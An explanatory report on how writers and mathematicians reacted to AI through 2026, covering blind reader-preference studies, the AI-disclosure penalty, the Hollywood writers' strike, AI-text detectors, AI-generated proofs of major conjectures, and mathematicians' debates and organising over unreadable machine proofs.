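OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before artists filled ArtStation with protest signs. It could draft a page in seconds, and developers train such chatbots partly on writers' own books. Writers therefore share the illustrators' complaints about copying and lost income, and many have sued too. Unlike illustrators, Hollywood's screenwriters also had a union strong enough to stop production.

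### Blind comparisons of poems and prose

The best-known early test used poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, took five poems each by ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 to imitate each poet and kept its first five attempts. When 1,634 people tried to tell the real poems from the imitations, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated the machine's poems about one point higher than the poets' for overall quality on a seven-point scale.

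These were lay readers, and about 90% of those in the sorting experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery think such readers liked the imitations because they were simple and direct, and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. Chaucer's poems were probably harder still because his English is more than 600 years old. The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). His judgment and Porter and Machery's explanation could both be right, since a poem can please people who rarely read poetry and still be badly made.

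Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, set a harder test and used expert as well as lay judges. They paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs), to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Three AI models received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages by each author. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

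Each blind comparison paired a human passage with an AI one. The 28 writers judged each other's work but never their own, and 516 college-educated general readers judged the same pairs. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Judges | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
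| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. The ratio for the writers' 74% is 8.16, for example. It divides the odds that a judge picks the AI passage by the odds that the judge picks the human one, which squares the ordinary odds of about 2.9 to 1. (The percentages for prompted AI come from converting the paper's ratios in the same way.)

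Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing clichés and other habits that put off the expert judges. Those habits hardly bothered general readers, whose preference for AI is an average over very different tastes. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the writers.

The human writers were also imitating other writers. A student wrote the human passage in the Margaret Atwood pairs, so the test can't show that anyone prefers the machine to Atwood herself. The fine-tuned model was also trained on hundreds of times more of each author's text than the sample passages contained, and 450 words are too few to test a plot. On the other hand, all three models date from 2024, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

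Two tests from 2026 support different conclusions. In March, Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson of the New York Times published an online quiz of five pairs of short passages, which Tures describes in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* They asked an AI to choose a piece of strong writing and produce its own version. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI's writing. With so many readers, chance can't explain the result, but five pairs are far too few to represent prose in general.

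In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid fiction readers compared a professional translation of an 8,000-word book excerpt with a machine translation. They chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%) when reading closely, and in 19 of 30 when reading for immersion, though the second result could be chance. They had trouble telling which version was the machine's, so they weren't simply favouring human work. The machine's version scored higher on every automatic measure of quality, including ratings by other AI models. A publisher that relied on those scores would choose the version its keenest readers like less.

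Blind preferences may also matter in court. When American courts decide whether copying is fair use, they consider its effect on the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that large numbers of AI books could harm authors' sales. He thought well-known authors would suffer least. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree, because readers in their experiment liked imitations of well-known authors, and because fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81. But those readers' preferences may not predict sales, because they saw no authors' names, while someone buying an Atwood novel sees hers on the cover.

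### What an AI label does to a story

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans used 16 experiments with 27,491 people to measure how much lower people rate writing when told that AI wrote it. In most of the experiments, everyone read poems or stories by ChatGPT, but some were told that a person had written them. Telling people that AI was the author lowered their ratings of the writing by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works.

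The researchers tried to eliminate the penalty by comparing poems with prose and first-person with third-person narrators, and by giving the AI a name and a face. In one experiment the penalty shrank when the characters were aliens, but this result did not replicate reliably. Readers also marked down five prize-winning human stories from 2018 to 2022 when the researchers labelled them as AI-written. The penalty was just as large when readers were told that a person had written the stories using AI. Novelists who admit to a little AI help may therefore face the full penalty, which gives them a strong reason not to disclose it.

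In every experiment that measured how authentic the writing seemed, differences in perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty. Two experiments also measured whether readers felt that AI threatened their identity, and that feeling did not account for the penalty. This counts against Millet and colleagues' explanation for pictures, that people rate AI's work lower to defend a belief in human uniqueness. The evidence isn't decisive, because readers who dislike a story for any reason may also call it inauthentic. Most of these readers also weren't writers, so they had less of their identity at stake.

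Neither familiarity with AI nor first reading an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities made a consistent difference to the penalty. It was still there in June 2024, fifteen months after the first experiment, though that is a short time for people to get used to AI.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no clear penalty for naming an AI as the author. They gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by the AI model Claude and named the author as "J. Taylor", as Claude, or not at all. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with J. Taylor as the author, 4.52 with Claude and 4.37 with no author named, and the differences were small enough to be chance. But the rating with Claude as the author was about 4% lower than with J. Taylor, which is close to the average penalty that Raj and colleagues found. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size,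 so its results are compatible with a small penalty or with none.

The label had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They guessed that J. Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on it and Claude about 6. In every group, people who guessed a longer time enjoyed the story more. People with a good opinion of AI were also much more willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name. Attitudes to AI may therefore matter more than familiarity with it.

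People's bias against machine-written stories also seems to depend on whether money is at stake. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) showed 654 Americans the first half of a story by GPT-4. Half of the readers believed that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and half knew that ChatGPT had. Abel and Johnson then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up to read the end, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The two groups offered almost the same, and they had spent almost the same time reading. Yet the group that knew about ChatGPT afterwards rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a small to moderate difference.

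Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so, but this is weak evidence of hypocrisy. The readers were already halfway through the story and wanted to know what happened, the sums were tiny, and nobody was watching. Someone who would never pick up an AI novel in a shop might still pay a few cents to finish one.

### The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023. Its demands included minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms, better payments from streaming and limits on AI. The guild asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody would train AI on members' work. By the guild's account, the studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology.

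The writers feared for their pay, and that fear made sense even if the machine wrote badly. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for a first draft, so a studio could generate a poor script in a minute, call it the first draft, and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Nobody had shown that a chatbot could write a better screenplay than a professional, so the writers were not reacting to being outperformed.

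The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 24 September, and the strike lasted 148 days, according to Rutgers. The contract addressed the rewrite problem by not counting AI output as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit, as Loeb & Loeb's *AI Related Terms of Hollywood Writer's Strike Settlement* (2023) explains. A writer who receives an AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer and earns the first writer's fee. According to WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence*, studios must also tell writers when the material they are given is AI-generated, and can't force writers to use AI.

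Writers resisted AI collectively through the WGA contract, but they may still use it if the studio consents. One writer told LAist, in *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, that the guild wanted to be open to future uses, then added, "Every writer I know loathes it."

The guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already prohibited training AI on its members' scripts, but it did not win a ban. By 2025 its magazine, Written By, was accusing AI developers of "mass theft" and urging the studios to "come off the sidelines".

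In April 2026, WGA members approved a new four-year contract by 4,282 votes to 456, without another strike. It keeps all the 2023 terms on AI, including those on credit and fees, but adds little on training beyond a right to information. According to the WGA's *Know Your Rights*, a studio that licenses scripts to a developer to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild in writing and state any payment to writers. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the studios refused to promise any payment. During the negotiations, Hollywood was making fewer shows and the guild's health fund needed rescuing.

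Few other writers could copy the strike. Screenwriters work for a small number of studios that need scripts every week. American novelists mostly count as independent businesses, which competition law generally stops from bargaining together over prices. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the 28 writers from the imitation contest. Several of those interviewed wanted stronger unions. One thought that American literary novelists were often too well off to have developed the solidarity of science-fiction writers.

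### Bans, certificates and accusations

Science-fiction writers were among the first to set limits on machine-written work. In February 2023 the magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories for several weeks because its editor, Neil Clarke, had received hundreds of machine-written ones in a month. Clarke complained that there were far too many and that they were bad. He was objecting to spam, which is a different problem from machines that write well.

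Literary prizes have differed on whether to accept writing made partly with AI. In January 2024 Rie Kudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize for a novel, then said that about 5% of it came word for word from ChatGPT. She kept the prize. In December 2025 the organisation that runs the Nebula Awards for science fiction announced that writers could enter work made partly with AI if they disclosed it. Members protested, and within days the organisation barred such work.

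The Authors Guild, which represents American book authors, introduced a "Human Authored" certificate in January 2025. Authors sign a declaration that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and may then print the guild's mark on the book. The guild does not test the manuscript and cannot watch it being written, so the certificate depends on authors' honesty and their fear of exposure.

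Some sellers have a lot to gain from not disclosing their use of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a study by Chakrabarty and others that ran AI detectors on 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon. Books with a lot of detected AI text reached top sales ranks, and none of them disclosed it.

Software can enforce a ban only against careless writers. In the imitation contest, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted AI but only 3% of those from fine-tuned AI. It wrongly flagged none of the 150 human passages, though an error rate of up to about 2% could still produce that result. Even a small error rate matters when most writers are honest. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports that the news site Semafor ran Pangram on 310 guest columns from three leading American newspapers,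 and Pangram labelled 10 of them at least 80% AI. If Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of human columns, about six of those ten writers would be innocent, but if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, probably none would be.

Earlier detectors were much worse. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven of them on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors labeled 61% of these essays AI-generated, though they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. They treated plain, predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people often write that way in a second language.

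People who accuse others of using AI also rely on style. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham took the word "delve" in an email as a sign of ChatGPT, and many Nigerians replied that it was ordinary in their English. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reviews earlier experiments and finds that people judging the output of newer models often do no better than chance, even when they feel certain. In Porter and Machery's sorting experiment, the five poems readers were least likely to call human were all by human poets. But Dibia cites evidence that people who use chatbots for writing every day can identify AI non-fiction accurately.

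To study accusations outside the laboratory, Dibia used an AI model to score 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Of the reviewers, 4.4% suspected that AI had written the book. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35% (13 of 37 reviews), followed by gardening books at 5.7%. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing.

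Dibia did not try to determine which accusations were true, so his figures can't show what share were false. That would require knowing how each accused author worked. An author can offer drafts and notes as evidence, but a chatbot can generate those too. Accusations do damage whether or not they are true, and a new author has less of a reputation to protect them than a famous one.

### Does good writing need a person behind it?

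A few weeks after the imitation contest, Chakrabarty and Dhillon showed the writers which passages AI had written, including some the writers had preferred. One writer called it "deeply distressing". Another had "never thought a machine would be capable of style". A third went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?"

Several then said that the value of writing lay more in its process and intention than in the finished prose. One described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking". They seem to have redefined what makes writing valuable, especially since creative writing programmes have told students for decades to find their voice and a machine had just imitated 30 voices. But some may have held this view all along, as the researchers had no record of what each writer valued beforehand.

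Readers have probably always cared who wrote a text. In 1995 Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, an acclaimed memoir of a childhood in Nazi concentration camps. A journalist and then a historian found that he had spent the war in Switzerland, and his German publisher withdrew the book in 1999. The book was as well written as before, but readers had valued it as testimony, and it could not be testimony if the author had not been in the camps. They applied this standard to a human author long before machines could write memoirs.

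A more ordinary example is a letter of condolence, which a widow values because a friend took the time to think about her husband. If the friend paid a better writer to write it, the letter would do better in a blind comparison but lose most of its worth. Fiction may be partly like this. One of the interviewed writers said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side". A blind comparison removes that expectation, so it can measure the quality of the prose but can't show whether the author matters.

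The argument is weaker for other kinds of writing. Few buyers mind when a ghostwriter wrote a celebrity's memoir, and people read Homer without knowing who he was. In 1946 the critics William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that a poem should not be judged by its author's intentions, and generations of students learned to read that way. Ghostwriters and Homer were human, but a critic who taught that only the words count and now insists on a human author has changed the standard.

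People can also sincerely come to value something because machines made it scarce. Abel and Johnson compare human writing to handmade goods, which cost more than factory goods that work equally well. Before factories, a potter couldn't charge extra for making a pot by hand, since everyone did. Buyers who pay extra now aren't deceiving themselves unless they also insist that the handmade pot works better.

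Some readers appear not to want an author. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of it, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of users generate fiction. Some of these heavy users repeatedly asked for the same story with small changes, over long periods. Few novelists would do this, and these readers may like the machine partly because they don't have to share the story with anyone.

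## Mathematicians in 2026

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, so it leaves less room for disagreement than a comparison of two pieces of writing. When AI systems began to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, there was little doubt that they had done it. Mathematicians have argued more about what a proof is for and what is left for them to do.

Few mathematicians expected this so soon. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and predicted that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. His forecast now looks cautious, but according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), mathematicians took it as a joke at the time because he had only two data points.

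### From May to November

In mid-May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed 80 years ago. The conjecture concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians thought a known arrangement was close to the best possible, so they had tried to prove the conjecture. Schneier and Rafi (2026) explain in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that the model found better arrangements using algebraic number theory, which specialists in this problem had little reason to try.

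On 2 June a group of researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. The signatories want to preserve the idea that a proof should give people understanding as well as certainty, and they want named people to take responsibility for each result. Their 23 recommendations include disclosing any use of AI and crediting only humans as authors.

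On 7 July, three mathematicians reported that an AI system called Danus had solved the central problem of a paper by one of them and written an equivalent proof, without access to the original. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, treats this as a turning point because machines could now produce whole papers as well as counterexamples. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed, with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet.

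Days later, on 24 July, Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, spoke about AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. According to Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, many in the hall felt completely lost. Another speaker there had begun preparing a public lecture, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), in early May, and had thought then that it would take several slides to persuade mathematicians that chatbots could sometimes help with research.

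On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. A dispute over credit broke out immediately, because mathematicians who had used AI on closely related problems had posted their own results hours earlier.

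Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a statement about a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of their discipline. They argued that mathematics exists to give people insight as well as solutions, and that mass-produced proofs endanger the culture that provides that insight. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao signed, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. By late September about 8,000 people had endorsed the statement.

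OpenAI released 722 more papers on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that they covered 372 groups of results, and that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. They put the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

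On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians consider it the most important problem in their subject, and it had been open for 167 years. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the news to waking up and finding the mountain outside the bedroom window gone.

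A few hours later Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same problem for 12 years without AI and wrote his proof for people to read. The Chinese technology site APPSO reports that Vakil and his colleagues had planned to have experts examine it for another year before releasing it, but gave up the plan because of Anthropic's announcement. A computer had already checked the proof Anthropic announced, but nobody could read it.

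### Checking a proof without understanding it

Most proofs are arguments in ordinary language and symbols, and they leave out steps that an expert can fill in. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician might write only that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). In a formal proof she has to spell out everything, including what "even" means and which rule of arithmetic lets her factor out the 2. She writes the proof in a special programming language, most often Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by a permitted rule.

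This kind of checking requires no insight. If someone solves a Rubik's cube in front of you, you can confirm that every turn was legal and that the cube ended up solved without understanding why those turns worked.

The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed it, and other mathematicians had checked it themselves with several different programs. Yet Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of formal proof, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

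The kernel doesn't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the one mathematicians care about. A slip in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and a dishonest author could add an extra assumption. People therefore have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. They have done so for the Riemann hypothesis. In the October release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but four days later Leech and colleagues had found nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

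AI proofs may be hard to read partly because of how companies train their models. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that the most important reward in training is the proof checker's verdict, which doesn't depend on how clear the proof is. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that the AI proofs it examined tended to build things up from basic facts where a human would cite a known theorem. Readers who expect this may find such proofs easier to follow, and developers might be able to train models to cite known theorems instead.

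Alpöge also made things worse on purpose by exaggerating the length of a readable version. He first said he hadn't posted one in ordinary language because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, gave the real length as 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Nobody knows yet how short a readable version could be.

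### What people predicted in August

Anthropic had already set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer, without success. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, praised the result but saw "no pathway for any of these approaches" to prove the hypothesis itself. About three months before the proof came, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had brought a solution any closer.

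Maynard was talking about particular methods and may have been right about them, since the November proof may work quite differently. Schneier, a security expert, and Rafi, a mathematician, made a broader claim on 28 August, eleven days before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result. They wrote that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

Schneier and Rafi accepted every result up to that point and called some stunning, so it would be unfair to call this denial. They said machines were good at finding counterexamples and recombining known techniques, but had not yet built a substantial new theory. They also expected this to change, possibly within months. It is hard to say whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory until somebody has understood it.

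Their comparison with experienced mathematicians was harder to defend, because there was already evidence against it. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems that they had solved but never posted online. Experts then refereed answers from four AI systems, which used models that were publicly available by the end of May. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an acceptable proof, usually at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars. An experienced mathematician would probably struggle to solve seven problems from such different fields, although she might do better than the machines in her own field.

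### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a formal check isn't enough. An ordinary proof lets readers believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle they can go through it themselves. It also contains ideas that other mathematicians can discuss and reuse. Many people regard formal proofs as the ideal, but De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to adopt a new ideal that requires proofs to be intelligible and shareable.

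Mathematicians wanted intelligible proofs long before 2026. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Many mathematicians were unhappy, and William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in a 1994 essay that few of them doubted the result but they wanted to understand it as well as know it was true. De Toffoli herself wrote about the importance of shareable arguments in 2021. Scientific American's *The Scariest Problem in Math* (2026) reports that a group of mathematicians at a Harvard workshop in October 2024 agreed that they didn't mind whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof. They now have the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, but no proof they can read.

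Refusing to call the result a proof seems new. Mathematicians complained about the four-colour proof, but most of them, including Thurston, still called it one. For most of history, the only way to check a proof was to follow the argument, so mathematicians didn't have to choose between checking a proof and understanding it. Now that they can check a proof without understanding it, it's reasonable to say which matters more. But someone who reserves the word "proof" for arguments that people understand has changed a standard that the discipline applied fifty years ago.

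The point about trust is also weaker than it first appears. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check on the Riemann proof, using any of several checking programs. By contrast, the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a sort of periodic table for symmetry, fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and nearly everyone who uses it trusts the people who wrote it.

The result also had mathematical value. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these became theorems without the "if", although no human had read the proof. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argued in February that a sound AI proof has value only where it stimulates human mathematicians. The new theorems are hard to reconcile with that view, but the paper appeared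 before the year's big results, so its argument was not invented to explain away a defeat.

### From proving to digesting

Tao would rather change what mathematicians reward. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the written version of his lecture, he starts with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and repeatedly finds it inadequate. Someone also has to verify the solutions and explain them clearly. Other mathematicians then have to absorb them into their own work, and the important ones should eventually go into textbooks, with improved proofs.

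These goals used to go together. A mathematician who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, which others learned and taught to students, so the profession could reward whoever proved a theorem first and achieve its other goals with little extra effort. Tao argues that AI separates these goals by producing proofs faster than people can absorb them. He would therefore give less prestige to proving and more to what he calls digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and rewriting. He also suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof that no human can explain "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it.

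Tao cites Thurston's essay and a 2007 article of his own on what makes mathematics good, so he held these values earlier. But the profession gave its prizes and jobs mainly to people who proved things first, and Tao admits that solving problems was the only stage mathematicians had ever made an explicit goal. His proposal is therefore partly a redefinition, though he says so openly and explains what the old standard missed. He also made it before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, asking his audience to suppose that such capabilities would arrive.

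A harder problem is that machines may learn to digest proofs too. Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample on his blog and disclosed that he was reporting ideas from an AI. Weinreich compares the human role here to that of a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Tao replies, in effect, that a community has to decide for itself what to accept. That is true, but it doesn't mean that anyone will pay for that work.

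Weinreich also thinks that people understand a proof best by writing it. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that mathematicians discover things and clarify their definitions as they write. If so, a generation that only studies machine proofs may understand less than the generation that wrote its own. A young mathematician described reading an AI proof as crossing a bridge between two mountain peaks without ever touching the rock of the valley.

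### Graduate students and postdocs

That description comes from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey by three members of the mathematics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wanted to hear from people without the secure jobs of Tao and the other Fields medallists. Between 17 September and 8 October, 268 people at nearly 60 institutions answered, most of them in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts.

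Of the 266 who answered a question about their future, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months. That is about 186 people. Many had nonetheless taken up AI, often at their own expense. Of the 181 who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% paid out of their own pockets, 23% had access through a department or university and 12% got it free from an AI company. (They could tick more than one answer.)

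The authors call the survey an informal temperature check. They asked colleagues to forward it to their departments, and it also spread through group chats, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, so the results may understate the pessimism that followed. An answer of "less likely" could mean anything from slight doubt to a decision to leave. The survey didn't measure how many would have lost confidence in an ordinary autumn, when many of them are applying for scarce jobs.

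The written comments help explain the figure. Some respondents feared for their jobs. One imagined a university choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor. Others feared that someone would use AI to solve their problem before they did, and one had already avoided at least two projects for this reason. These are realistic threats. Another respondent described a more symbolic loss, saying it was hard to go to seminars when no individual's work would matter much in future. Someone else didn't enjoy doing mathematics with as much AI as possible, and might prefer to leave if the job required it.

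A few respondents showed something closer to denial. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, one called AI "deeply incompetent at original research" and suspected that mathematicians who praised it were modestly crediting it with their own ideas. But this respondent had tried AI, and others also reported faulty proofs and invented computer code, so the opinion may come more from bad experience with ordinary chatbots than from pride.

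Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes an angry audience that interrupted every slide with questions. Unlike Lee Sedol, who had a long career before he retired from Go, these students had not yet started theirs.

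### The fall in computer science enrolment

Computer science enrolment in the United States also fell in 2026. Wounded pride is a poor explanation, because 18-year-olds choosing a degree usually haven't built an identity around programming and have no status as programmers to lose.

Job prospects are a more likely reason, since students often choose a degree with a career in mind. Computer science enrolment also fell steeply after the dot-com crash of 2000, although no machine was outperforming programmers then.

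Mathematics students may leave for the same reason. But a doctoral student who gave up better-paid work to do mathematics cares about more than pay, and losing the work itself may matter to her as much as losing a salary.

### Mathematicians who welcome AI

Some mathematicians who accept that machines are better at proving theorems are still hopeful. In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) says that AI now proves and checks results better than the best humans, and calls this perhaps the deepest crisis in the subject's history. He sketches a future in which mathematicians stop thinking of themselves as mountain climbers and become miners, working beside machines or competing with them. A "Mathematical Universal Machine" would measure progress, and people would publish papers mainly to help one another understand it.

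Others already use AI in more modest ways. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) collects examples from leading mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks its output independently. Martin Hairer, an earlier medallist, looks for errors in the output, traces the sources of ideas and rewrites the text in his own words. As recently as December 2025, another medallist, Hugo Duminil-Copin, described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription.

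Many of the young mathematicians in the survey also described gains from AI. They could get a question about a paper answered without waiting for a supervisor, or find one lemma (a minor result used in a larger proof) in a thousand-page textbook. One got stuck less often because AI kept supplying suggestions, but had missed obvious ideas that weren't among them. Another was relieved that AI might end the pressure to publish constantly. Some had never done mathematics mainly to be first. One of these thought it inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then give it up because a machine did it better.

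Public interest hasn't faded either, at least among mathematicians. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne explain the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

However, not everyone who adopts AI is enthusiastic about it. Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he couldn't promise them research careers, and he is spending an academic leave working on AI safety at OpenAI. One survey respondent would have preferred never to use AI in mathematics but felt unable to compete without it, and would gladly have followed a rule limiting everyone's use. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that at least some humans can still add value to AI's work. It also argues that the community should protect mathematicians who avoid AI, because they might be needed.

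### The Association for Human Mathematics

A mathematician who gives up AI on their own may fall behind, but a group can agree to give it up together. Weinreich called for such a collective refusal in an essay drafted in late July. He proposed that departments reserve some jobs for mathematicians who don't use AI, and that journals certify who understands a result. About 150 mathematicians wrote to him within six weeks. On 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 100 launched the Association for Human Mathematics.

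The Association for Human Mathematics' *Membership commitment* requires all members to pledge not to give commercial AI companies their labour, advice or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI. Members may also join an "AI-free caucus", whose members don't use AI models in their research. The association lists 808 members, and 532 (about two-thirds) belong to the caucus. The association is much smaller than the group that endorsed the Fields medallists' statement, but its members have promised to limit their own conduct, while the endorsers only had to agree with a text.

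The Association for Human Mathematics can't stop a company from solving problems, whereas Hollywood's screenwriters could stop production. Nine leading mathematicians who formed an advisory group for AI companies on 21 September couldn't stop one either. They began by asking the companies not to test advanced problems on unreleased models. OpenAI published its 722 papers about two weeks later. The association's *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of ignoring the group while claiming legitimacy from it, and described the release as a demonstration of power, not scholarship.

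The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes beyond mathematics, declaring that "AI corporations urgently require democratic oversight". It argues that systems able to answer deep scientific questions bring other kinds of power, some of which could threaten lives, and that a few companies now hold this power. The statement doesn't specify what form the oversight should take.

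The association also wrote that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. That caution was fair on the day of the announcement, but the Lean organisations completed their checks the next day. The case for oversight doesn't depend on this doubt and is, if anything, stronger when the proof is correct, because a company that can prove the Riemann hypothesis has a more powerful system than one that only says it can.

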